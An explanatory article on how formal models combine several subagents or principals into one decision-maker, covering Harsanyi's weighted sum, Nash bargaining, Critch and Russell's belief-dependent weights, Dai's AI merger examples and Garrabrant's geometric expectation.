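# Bargaining subagents in Garrabrant's geometric rationality and related formal models

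## What must be specified to combine several parts into one agent

Decision theory usually describes an agent with one set of goals and one set of beliefs, but many real decision-makers are divided. A person can want both a demanding career and long evenings at home. A married couple has to live in one city even if each spouse would have picked a different one, and a firm's departments can disagree about the budget. Several formal models treat such an agent as a collection of parts, or subagents, each with its own utility function (numbers that represent what it prefers) and sometimes its own beliefs. Combining the parts into a single decision-maker is harder than averaging, mostly because it isn't obvious what to average.

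Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, that serves several parties, which they called "principals". A principal plays the same role in the mathematics as a part does. Critch's earlier draft, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), introduced the problem with the examples of a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands, and two nations that might deploy a powerful AI system together. In 2019, John Wentworth modelled a single agent as a committee whose members must all approve a change. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of LessWrong posts, applied a rule from bargaining theory to couples, groups, and the conflicting preferences inside one person.

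### Utility functions and their arbitrary scale

These models start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 account of preference, in which an agent chooses among lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. The agent's ranking of lotteries must satisfy four conditions.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
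- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers B to A, it also prefers "C with probability p, otherwise B" to "C with probability p, otherwise A", for any C and any p below 1. The chance of C is the same either way, so it should not affect the choice.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. We can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that such an agent never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of the outcomes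 in it. Of the four conditions, Garrabrant gives up independence, and Wentworth's committee lacks completeness.

In Critch and Russell's cake example, Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for the whole, and Bob has the same utilities for his own share. Alice's numbers mean only that she values half a cake exactly as much as a two-in-three chance of a whole one. The numbers 0, 2/3 and 1 represent the same preferences, and so do 100, 120 and 130. In general, if U represents an agent's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zero points and degree sizes.

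This is why we can't simply add the utilities of different parts. With the numbers above, an even split totals 40 and giving everything to one person totals 30, so the split looks best. Multiplying Bob's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences, but the split then totals 220 and giving Bob the whole cake totals 300, so giving it all to Bob looks best.

### Pareto optimality and Harsanyi's weighted sum

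Some options are bad however the parts' utilities are scaled. A policy (a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do after each observation) is Pareto-optimal if every alternative that is better for one part is worse for another, with each part's expected utility calculated from its own beliefs. Splitting the whole cake and giving it all to Alice are both Pareto-optimal, but throwing half of it away is not. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, Critch gave a practical reason to look for Pareto-optimal plans. If negotiators overlook a change that would help one side without hurting the other, the plan may give that side less than it could get by walking away, and the talks collapse needlessly.

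The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed how much follows from a requirement of this kind when the group has to be rational as well. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility, and so does the overall ranking. Finally, if every individual finds A at least as good as B, then A is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for anyone. Under these conditions the overall ranking maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum:

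U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Greaves writes the sum without weights, which is equivalent because doubling a part's weight has the same effect as doubling all the values of its utility function. Rescaling the utility functions can therefore replace the weights.

Critch and Russell explain geometrically why the sum appears. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The agent may choose between policies at random before it starts, so every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, and the achievable points fill a convex polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the polygon's upper-right edge. Through any point on that edge runs a straight line with the whole polygon on one side, and the line's slope gives the weights. If Bob's weight is exactly zero, the rule may pick, among options equally good for Alice, one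 that is needlessly bad for Bob. In the cake example, the even split is a corner of the polygon, and any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds selects it, while a weight above two thirds gives her everything.

Harsanyi's theorem depends on the principals sharing beliefs. Critch told Filan that this key assumption goes unstated because everyone in Harsanyi's setting has access to the facts. When principals hold different beliefs, fixed weights can fail to be Pareto-optimal, and the agent has to shift weight toward the principals whose beliefs better predict its observations.

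Two further objections to the theorem apply even when beliefs are shared. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is not a sum of well-being, so Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no definite numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one. This dispute matters less here, because a merged agent needs a rule for choosing and can do without a measure of the good. The second objection is more troublesome, because the theorem requires the overall ranking to obey the expected-utility axioms. Greaves notes that critics have doubted whether it should, and a group that cares about fairness has some reason to drop this requirement.

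### Nash's product of gains

Harsanyi's theorem fixes the form of the rule and leaves the weights open, so it cannot by itself tell Alice and Bob how to divide anything. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to single out one option. It takes two things as given: the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities, including those that random mixtures produce, and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the utilities the two sides get if they fail to agree. Among the options that leave neither side below that point, the solution is the one that maximizes

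(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂)

Multiplying gains looks arbitrary at first, and the case for it comes from axioms. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, explained the method as listing general properties that a solution should have and deducing that only one possibility remains. (The same paper has a second route, through a model of the negotiation itself.) An online lesson, Axiom Academy's *Nash Bargaining Solution*, lists four properties:

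- Pareto efficiency: no other achievable option is better for both.
- Symmetry: players in identical positions get equal payoffs.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.
- Invariance: changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility function does not change the outcome.

The proof first uses invariance to move the disagreement point to (0, 0) and rescale both utilities so that the option with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No achievable option can then have utilities summing to more than 2, because mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. The achievable set therefore lies inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line on which the two utilities sum to 2. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency force the solution to be (1, 1). Removing the extra options leaves (1,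 1) available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution.

With no cake as the disagreement point, the even split scores 20 × 20 = 400, and giving everything to one person scores 0. Multiplying Bob's numbers by ten changes the scores to 4,000 and 0, so the choice stays the same. To give the parts unequal influence, one can drop the symmetry axiom and raise each gain to the power of that part's weight. Other axioms are possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also started from four axioms and proved that exactly one solution satisfies them, but their axioms and solution differ from Nash's.

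### Three inputs

Garrabrant divides the missing information into a probability, a zero point and a unit for each part. The probability comes from a thought experiment in which you forget who you are and ask how likely you are to be each person. It acts as a weight and can differ between people, especially if some of them may never exist. A utilitarian in this position maximizes expected utility averaged over the possible identities. An egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off, and will randomize between outcomes to do so.

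The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both fail if somebody chooses the units of utility badly, and Garrabrant illustrates each failure with a Muppet. Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units from every cookie, so a utilitarian should spend nearly all resources on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility ranges from zero to a tiny fraction of a unit across all possible worlds. If everyone else can simultaneously have far more utility than Oscar's maximum, an egalitarian should spend nearly everything on him. Rescaling an ordinary person's utility function is enough to cause either failure.

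In the cake example, making Bob's numbers ten times larger has opposite effects under the two rules. Maximizing the sum gives him the whole cake. Under the egalitarian rule, Alice now counts as the deprived one, so she gets the whole cake with probability 6/7 and they split it otherwise. Both then have an expected utility of about 28.6 on the new scale, but Bob gets very little cake.

| Rule | Weight for each part | Zero point | Unit |
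|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (utilitarian) | needed | not needed | needed |
| Best worst case (egalitarian) | not needed | needed | needed |
| Product of gains (Nash) | needed | needed | not needed |

Zero points don't affect which option has the highest sum, because moving one adds the same constant to every option. The weight and the unit do affect it, but they are multiplied together, so a single number combines two separate decisions. With the product, moving a zero point can change which option wins. Suppose Bob's disagreement point is 100 units worse than going without cake, while Alice's stays where it was. Bob's gains become 100, 120 and 130. Giving Alice everything now scores 30 × 100 = 3,000, against 20 × 120 = 2,400 for the split. Alice gets the whole cake because Bob gains so much from any agreement that an extra slice adds proportionally little.

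Garrabrant sees more hope of settling the weights and the zero points than the units, and much of the appeal of Nash's rule is that it doesn't depend on the units. The weights seem partly empirical, and the zero point could be an achievable default from which everyone can gain. Such a default is plausible for a couple or two firms, who can say roughly what would happen if they separated. The default is less clear for a person's wish for quiet evenings, because the wish can't separate from the person.

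### Dai's merger problem

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a 16 July post to the SL4 mailing list, suggested that AIs that want to cooperate could agree on weights and units once and then merge. Two corporations can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep managers acting in the owners' interest. Two AIs could build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and give it all their assets. They would only have to check the new AI once, during construction.

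By 7 September, Dai had found a counterexample, described in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Suppose a merged AI could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.95 or the staple goal with probability 0.94. If it maximizes the sum of the two utilities, it always pursues paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge. Dai argues that it should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success.

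No choice of weights makes a sum-maximizer strictly prefer a coin flip between paperclips and staples, since by independence no lottery is better than both of its outcomes. One ratio of weights makes the two plans tie, but the merged AI is then indifferent between paperclips, staples and the coin flip, so the slightest revision of its estimates makes it commit entirely to paperclips or entirely to staples.

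A later commenter on the example proposed flipping the coin first. Both AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and only then build a new AI that maximizes the winner's utility function. Before the toss, the paperclip AI has a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI has 47%. This works if the loser cannot back out after the toss. The new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, but the pair, considered as one agent before the toss, strictly prefers a lottery to either of its outcomes and so violates independence. Maximizing Nash's product gives the same fair coin if disagreement means ruin for both. If instead the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.5 and the staple AI with probability 0.3, it gives a coin that picks paperclips with probability of about 0.6. The 50% threshold therefore assumes two AIs of roughly equal strength.

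Dai's second example involves no conflict of goals. Two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 units, and trying a combination costs a dollar that is worth 2 units in other uses. Each is 90% confident in its own guess, but they guess differently because they began with different priors. Separately, each would try its guess, since the expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units is more than the dollar is worth. In *trade or merge?* Dai had assumed that a merged AI would average its makers' beliefs as well as their utilities. Such an AI would give each guess a probability of 0.45 and try neither, since it would expect only 1.35 units from an attempt.

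## Serving parts that hold different beliefs

The merged AI in Dai's safe example averages its makers' utilities and separately averages their beliefs. Critch and Russell showed that when two principals disagree about facts, an agent that pairs each principal's goals with that principal's beliefs can often offer a deal that both judge to be better.

In the full version of their cake example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will see a cake and then divide it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they tell the robot to split the cake, each gets 20 as before. If they tell it to give the whole cake, worth 30, to whoever guessed the colour, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and so does Bob, so both prefer the bet.

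The robot can't carry out this bet if it looks at the cake first and then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights. Whatever the colour, it splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it gives everything to whoever has the larger weight. If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half. Likewise, Bob would never get more than half if Alice's weight were exactly 2/3. So with any fixed pair of weights, at least one of them expects less than 27.

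### The theorem and its proof

The robot can carry out the bet if its weights depend on what it sees. Critch and Russell's Theorem 3 gives the exact rule. Let h be the history so far, made up of the agent's observations o and its past actions a. P₁(o | do a) is the probability that principal 1 gave in advance to those observations, supposing that the agent took those actions. (The "do" means that the agent's own choices don't count as evidence for anybody's beliefs.) E₁[U₁ | h, α] is the utility that principal 1 expects, by their own beliefs, if the agent now takes action α and then continues with its policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and summing to 1, such that after every history the policy picks an α that maximizes

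w₁ × P₁(o | do a) × E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ × P₂(o | do a) × E₂[U₂ | h, α]

With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, splitting scores 10, and giving Bob everything scores 1.5. A green cake swaps Alice's and Bob's numbers. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 produces the same bet.

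The proof begins with the geometry behind Harsanyi's rule, but the two axes of the graph now use different probabilities, Alice's for her expected utility and Bob's for his. A random mixture of policies still gives each of them a weighted average of those policies' expected utilities, so the achievable points still form a convex set, and a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. The exception for zero weights also remains. Critch's earlier draft avoids that exception with a looser definition, which counts a policy as Pareto-optimal unless some alternative is better for both principals.

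The weighted sum above is also a policy's expected payoff in a single decision problem that begins with a coin toss the agent never sees. With probability w₁, the world works as Alice believes and the payoff is her utility; with probability w₂, it works as Bob believes and the payoff is his. A Pareto-optimal policy for the two principals is therefore an optimal policy for a single agent facing this problem.

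An optimal policy for a single problem takes the best action after every history that can occur. The best action depends on the probability that the coin fell Alice's way, given what the agent has seen. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to w₁ × P₁(o | do a), the starting probability times the probability of the observations if Alice is right. Multiplying this product by the payoff that Alice's side expects, and adding the corresponding result for Bob, gives the formula.

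If the principals share all their beliefs, the two P factors are always equal and cancel. The weights then keep their initial values, which is Harsanyi's rule. If the principals share their goals instead, the formula reduces to maximizing one utility function under a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, the agent therefore still tries neither combination on Dai's safe, and this is Pareto-optimal if each AI counts any dollar spent as a loss. Trying one AI's guess has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 units under that AI's beliefs and −2 under the other's.

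The hidden coin is a strange fiction because it ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose goals count. Critch's draft suggests that people may do something similar. Many people report that observing the world can answer moral questions. If a person is roughly a Pareto-optimal mixture of several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, then evidence for one outlook's beliefs also raises the weight of its values. To that person, this could feel like finding out what is right.

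### Betting as Bayesian updating

Garrabrant's coin example shows the same update with money. Anyone can bet on either side of a coin at even odds. Garrabrant thinks heads has a 60% chance, a friend called Kelly thinks it has a 10% chance, and each has $100. Each divides the money between two possible future selves in proportion to their probability, and each self bets its whole share on the outcome in which it exists. Garrabrant puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, a net bet of $20 on heads. Dividing money this way is Kelly betting, the policy that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. A third bettor, Marge, has $200 and thinks Garrabrant and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she gives heads a 35% chance.

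| Bettor | Chance of heads | Starting money | Net bet | Money after heads | Next net bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | 60% | $100 | $20 on heads | $120 | $24 on heads |
| Kelly | 10% | $100 | $80 on tails | $20 | $16 on tails |
| Marge | 35% | $200 | $60 on tails | $140 | $8 on heads |

After heads, Garrabrant has six times as much money as Kelly. Garrabrant's hypothesis gave heads a 60% chance and Kelly's gave it 10%, so Bayes' rule also favours Garrabrant's by 6 to 1. Marge updates and now gives heads a 37/70 chance, about 53%. In both rounds her bet equals the combined bet of the other two, so a single agent with mixed beliefs behaves just like a pair of bettors who each hold one of those beliefs. This equivalence fails if everyone stakes everything on the side they think likelier, because Marge would then put $200 on tails while the other two bets would cancel out.

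At even odds, betting this way multiplies your money by twice the probability you gave to what happened. Relative wealth therefore shifts by the same factor as the weights in Theorem 3. The simple split depends on fair prices for both sides, because backing both outcomes would waste money if a winning dollar earned only 95 cents.

In 2021 the researcher Abram Demski connected the two results. When bettors trade with each other at odds set by the weighted average of their beliefs, Kelly betting moves money exactly as Bayes' rule moves probability. One can therefore read Theorem 3 as describing coalition members who Kelly-bet their influence. Demski found this odd, because the main sensible reason to Kelly-bet is that your utility grows with the logarithm of your stake, and utility doesn't grow that way with influence. When the robot divides the cake, raising Alice's weight from 0.4 to 0.6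 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 wins her the other half. A selfish member would care about such thresholds, but the Kelly formula doesn't account for them. Demski concluded that the bets must be altruistic, made because they are best for the coalition as a whole.

A commenter disagreed and asked what happens as half a cake becomes more valuable. Judging selfishly, Alice and Bob each prefer the colour bet until half a cake is worth 27. With equal starting weights, the robot also switches from the bet to splitting at 27. On this view, the influence Bob keeps if he loses reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a world he thought unlikely, rather than compensating him for losing. Demski conceded that all parties would selfishly consent to any bet that is a Pareto improvement.

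That is true by definition, but some shifts of weight do not benefit everyone. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.85. Under fixed weights she always gets the whole cake, worth 30. Under Theorem 3 with the same starting weights, a green cake lowers her weight to about 0.39 and the robot splits the cake, so she expects 29 while Bob's expectation rises from 0 to 18. A selfish Alice would refuse this change unless she got something in return. So whether the bets are selfish depends on what the parties would have had without them.

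### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind. It moved around FrozenLake, a grid with two goal squares. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it hadn't chosen.

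When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame, it had made eight successful moves in a row and turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 had been certain of such a run, while Principal 2 had given it a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of their weights had shifted about sixfold in Principal 1's favour. On slippery ice, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2. No later evidence could have restored that weight, so a principal that is certain of a belief risks permanently losing its influence over the agent.

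Desai and colleagues also examined when a losing principal would be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point on the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in the world the loser believed in and averaged the reward. Principal 2's expected reward held up until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. Principal 1's expected reward vanished with the first slip. These runs confirm that the program behaves as the theorem requires, but the principals were pairs of assumptions written into the program, so the experiment can't show whether real parties would accept the result.

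### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want the cake bet, but it is less clear that anyone should advise them to make it. They accept it only because their beliefs differ. If they shared a belief that gave red a probability of q, Alice would expect 30q from the bet and Bob 30(1 − q), which total 30 whatever q is, while splitting gives a total of 40. For both to prefer the bet, q would have to be above 2/3 and below 1/3 at once, which is impossible.

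Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argued that agreement of this kind should not count in favour of an option. In Mongin's example, a poor country is offered a free bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. Everybody is in favour, but Mongin holds that this gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge, though the funder has no reason to oppose it either. A preference alone is not a reason, so the funder has to look at the people's reasons, and these contradict each other.

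Mongin connects this with an impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes that every individual and the group satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, under which an agent has one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome. If the individuals differ in both beliefs and goals, a group that respects every unanimous strict preference must take its beliefs or its utilities from a single individual. Under a stronger Pareto condition, no consistent group preference exists. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this result because it does not satisfy Savage's axioms. How much it values cake for Alice depends on the cake's colour, which neither Alice nor Bob cares about. According to Mongin, most writers would rather keep the axioms and drop the Pareto condition.

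Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, proposed narrowing the condition so that unanimity binds society only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. In their example of a duel, each gentleman values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so both want to fight only if each puts his own chance of winning above five in six. They proved that the narrower condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utility function are linear combinations of the individuals' probabilities and utility functions, respectively. Dai had assumed this design in *trade or merge?* With equal weights, it gives red and green even chances and always splits the cake.

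Averaging beliefs has a problem of its own, which Mongin illustrates with an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume that the other drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the number is even, but any average of their beliefs still favors "odd".

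Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a milder test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept a unanimous preference for a trade if some single belief, which nobody needs to hold, would make everyone prefer it. The cake bet fails this test. A venture capitalist's deal with a start-up founder can pass, even if the founder thinks success is 90% likely and the investor only 30%. Suppose the investor puts in $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. The investor gains on average at any probability of success above one in six, and the founder is glad to shed the risk, so the deal's appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement. The dispute continues. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility theorems about groups with uncertain probabilities to spurious unanimity.

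These objections are strongest against an outside planner, who can decline to act on a spurious agreement. Alice and Bob have no planner above them, and if they both want the bet, a robot that refuses it may lose their business. A person with conflicting parts is more like the planner, because they can notice that two parts favour a plan for incompatible reasons and look for evidence before letting the parts bet.

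### Critch's reservations

Speaking to Filan, Critch presented the theorem as a description of what Pareto-optimal agents must do, not as advice, and also called it a negative result because the process can end badly for some of the people it serves. Critch used the interview as an example. If Critch had agreed to it believing that the recording software protected privacy, while Filan knew that it didn't, the agreement would have been a bet that Critch was bound to lose. A long-running AI system built on the theorem would settle a small bet of this kind at every step, and a principal with inaccurate beliefs would keep losing influence. Those same beliefs would have made the deal look attractive to the principal in the first place.

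Critch therefore sees a conflict between getting people to cooperate and treating them fairly, and has no formula for the right balance. Filan objected that stock markets also reward people who know more, yet seem stable. Critch cited Occupy Wall Street as a revolt against the best predictors accumulating most of the resources. Critch would like the principals to share information before they hand over control, because talking can improve beliefs but not preferences.

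The theorem assumes that the principals have finished this discussion. They know each other's beliefs, know that the others know them, and so on, and still don't want to revise their own. Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree in this situation, so the principals must have started with different ones. Critch finds different priors realistic but doubts that people ever fully understand their disagreements. For example, two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy causes distress without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". If a disagreement rests on a misunderstanding or on private information, a bet may transfer influence for no good reason. In the urn example, both people would change their answers as soon as they compared them. In his draft, Critch suggests that Alice might give up some weight in exchange for what Bob knows,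 and warns that principals may misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

The parties also have to stay bound by the deal after they lose. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob can expect nothing from the deal and would rather cancel it. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts help only if the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled, and they leave for future work the case in which principals keep some control over the agent. Alice and Bob could build a robot that neither can reprogram, but a person can't bind their own parts this way. Someone whose wish for quiet evenings no longer influences the plan still has the wish, and may abandon the plan because of it.

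## Choosing one compromise by Nash bargaining

Critch and Russell worked out how the principals' weights should change as evidence comes in, but left the principals to choose the starting weights. The principals can choose them by maximizing Nash's product of gains. Garrabrant rewrote that product as a geometric average, which extends it to any number of parts with unequal influence.

### The geometric expectation

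An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. A geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. If outcome x has probability P(x) and a value f(x) that is never negative, then

G[f] = f(x₁)^P(x₁) × f(x₂)^P(x₂) × …

An even chance of $50 or $200 has an ordinary expectation of $125 and a geometric expectation of √(50 × 200) = $100. The logarithm of the geometric expectation G[f] is the expected logarithm of f, so maximizing one also maximizes the other. In *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant prefers to work with G[f], partly because the geometric expectation of wealth is in dollars, whereas the expected logarithm is in "log dollars", which have no clear meaning.

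Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric expectation depends on where you measure from. A commenter on the post imagined a coin flip that pays either one cent or $100. The geometric expectation of the payoff alone is $1, which is far too low. Someone who already has $1,000 should use total wealth instead, which gives a geometric expectation of about $1,048.81, slightly less than the ordinary expectation of $1,050.

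Garrabrant's combined agent uses both kinds of average. It first works out each part's ordinary expected utility from a lottery L, measured from that part's zero point. It then takes the geometric expectation over the parts and chooses the lottery with the highest score:

score(L) = E_L[U₁]^w₁ × E_L[U₂]^w₂ × …

The exponents add up to 1. Garrabrant also calls them the parts' "power", which helps distinguish them from the weights in a sum. With two equally powerful parts, the score is the square root of Nash's product, so the same option maximizes both.

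Another commenter asked why the formula doesn't use geometric averages throughout. With Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, that would make flipping a fair coin score no better than a ruinous war. The flip scores well under the actual formula because it gives each AI nearly a 50% chance of success. If the formula also averaged geometrically over the two outcomes of the flip, each AI's chance of getting nothing would reduce the flip's value to that AI to zero.

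The ordinary average inside the formula also has a drawback, since it can lead the rule to rate a compromise no higher than a coin toss. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the same rule to a person unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parts, and the person's confidence in each theory is its power. Under this rule, a donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare will want to split the budget, even if, according to each theory, every extra dollar given to a cause is worth as much as the last. But the rule rates the split no higher than a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the toss.

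The formula also works for parts with different beliefs if each expectation uses that part's own probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal power in Critch and Russell's cake problem, and getting no cake is the zero point. The colour bet gives each of them an expectation of 27, for a product of 729, while always splitting the cake gives a product of 400. No other policy has a larger product, because the two expectations never total more than 54, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal.

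Each part's weight in the corresponding sum is proportional to its power divided by its gain at the solution. Alice and Bob have the same power and, on the scales they are using, the same gain, so their starting weights are one half each. If Bob's utilities were ten times larger, he would gain 270 and the weights would be 10/11 for Alice and 1/11 for Bob, but the robot would still make the same bet.

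### Units on which utilitarians and egalitarians agree

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules can both give bad results when the units are badly chosen. But Garrabrant proved that, for any given powers and zero point, some choice of units makes both rules recommend the Nash solution. The proof assumes that the agent can randomize and that some option gives every part a positive gain.

If A is the option with the highest score, we can rescale the utility functions so that every part gains exactly 1 from it. Rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same constant, so A still wins. With this scaling, a utilitarian who weights each part by its power can't do better than A. If some option B had a higher weighted average gain, 1 + ε, then mixing a tiny probability q of B into A would raise the average gain by qε. Near 1, a number and its logarithm grow at the same rate, so the average logarithm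 of the gains would also rise by about qε. But that average is the logarithm of the score, which A already maximizes, so no such B exists.

No option is better by the egalitarian standard either, which compares options by the gain of the worst-off part. If an option gave the worst-off part a gain above 1, every part's gain would be above 1, and so would the average.

Garrabrant originally said that the Nash solution was almost the only option with this property. After a commenter asked where the proof showed this, Garrabrant corrected the post and gave a counterexample with three equally powerful people. The first can gain up to 1 whatever the others get, while the other two have gains b and c limited by b² + c² ≤ 1. The Nash solution sets b and c equal, at about 0.71. Suppose the first person's units are so small that their largest possible gain counts as 0.1. An egalitarian, who looks only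 at the worst-off person, accepts almost any division between the other two. A utilitarian accepts b = 0.6 and c = 0.8 if those two people's units are in the ratio 3 to 4, so both rules can agree on an option that isn't the Nash solution.

Requiring everyone to gain the same amount restores uniqueness. If we set that amount to 1 and the option also maximizes the average gain, as a utilitarian would want, then no alternative has an average gain above 1. The average of the gains' logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of their average, so no alternative has an average logarithm above 0. The equal option has an average logarithm of 0, so it maximizes the score, and only one set of gains can do that.

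### How the zero point changes the choice

Suppose an agent has two equally powerful parts. Option X gives them utilities of 4 and 2, option Y gives them 2 and 3, and the agent can also randomize between them. With the zero point at (1, 1), a lottery with probability q of X gives the parts gains of 1 + 2q and 2 − q. The product of these gains is 2 + 3q − 2q², which peaks at q = 3/4. The product there is 3.125, compared with 3 for X and 2 for Y.

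With the zero point at (0, 0), the product is (2 + 2q)(3 − q) = 6 + 4q − 2q². It rises until q reaches 1, so the agent chooses X for certain.

For a general zero point (d₁, d₂), the best probability of X is 1 + d₁/4 − d₂/2, capped to stay between 0 and 1. Within that range, raising the first part's zero by one unit makes its favourite, X, 25 percentage points more likely, while raising the second part's zero by one unit makes X 50 points less likely. So a part that can do better without an agreement gets a better deal. That is reasonable for two firms, but it gives each side a reason to exaggerate what it could get alone.

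The 75% lottery also illustrates Garrabrant's theorem. It gives the parts gains of 2.5 and 1.25 over (1, 1). If each part's utility is rescaled so that these gains both equal 1, X gives gains of 1.2 and 0.8, and Y gives 0.4 and 1.6. X, Y and every lottery between them total 2, so a utilitarian is indifferent, while an egalitarian picks the 75% lottery. In the original units, the utilitarian's total corresponds to a weighted sum with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. All of these options score 8/3, so maximizing the weighted sum permits the 75% lottery but gives no reason to prefer it.

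Parts of one person have no obvious fallback, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. The first gives each part its worst result among the available options, which here is (2, 2) and leads to a fair coin. They prove that whenever two parts rank two options in opposite ways, this fallback gives each part its favourite with a probability equal to its power, however strongly either part cares. The second is to pick one part at random, in proportion to power, and let it decide. In this example nothing is better for both parts than that lottery, so it is also the solution. The third is some outside default, such as doing nothing.

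The first candidate can depend on options that nobody would choose. Adding an option Z that gives both parts 0 would lower the worst results to (0, 0) and change the choice from the fair coin to X for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker with three reasonable proposals who also receives one for injecting rats with random chemicals. The fourth proposal shouldn't affect the choice among the other three, and it won't if the zero point depends only on Pareto-optimal options.

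### The geometric utilitarian theorem

In 2024, a LessWrong writer generalized the link between the product and the weighted sum. According to this geometric utilitarian theorem, every Pareto-optimal option maximizes the product of gains for some set of powers. The theorem assumes that no gains are negative and that the achievable gains form a closed, bounded and convex set. If an option gives the parts gains g₁, g₂, … and maximizes a sum with weights v₁, v₂, …, the required powers are

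wᵢ = vᵢgᵢ / (v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …)

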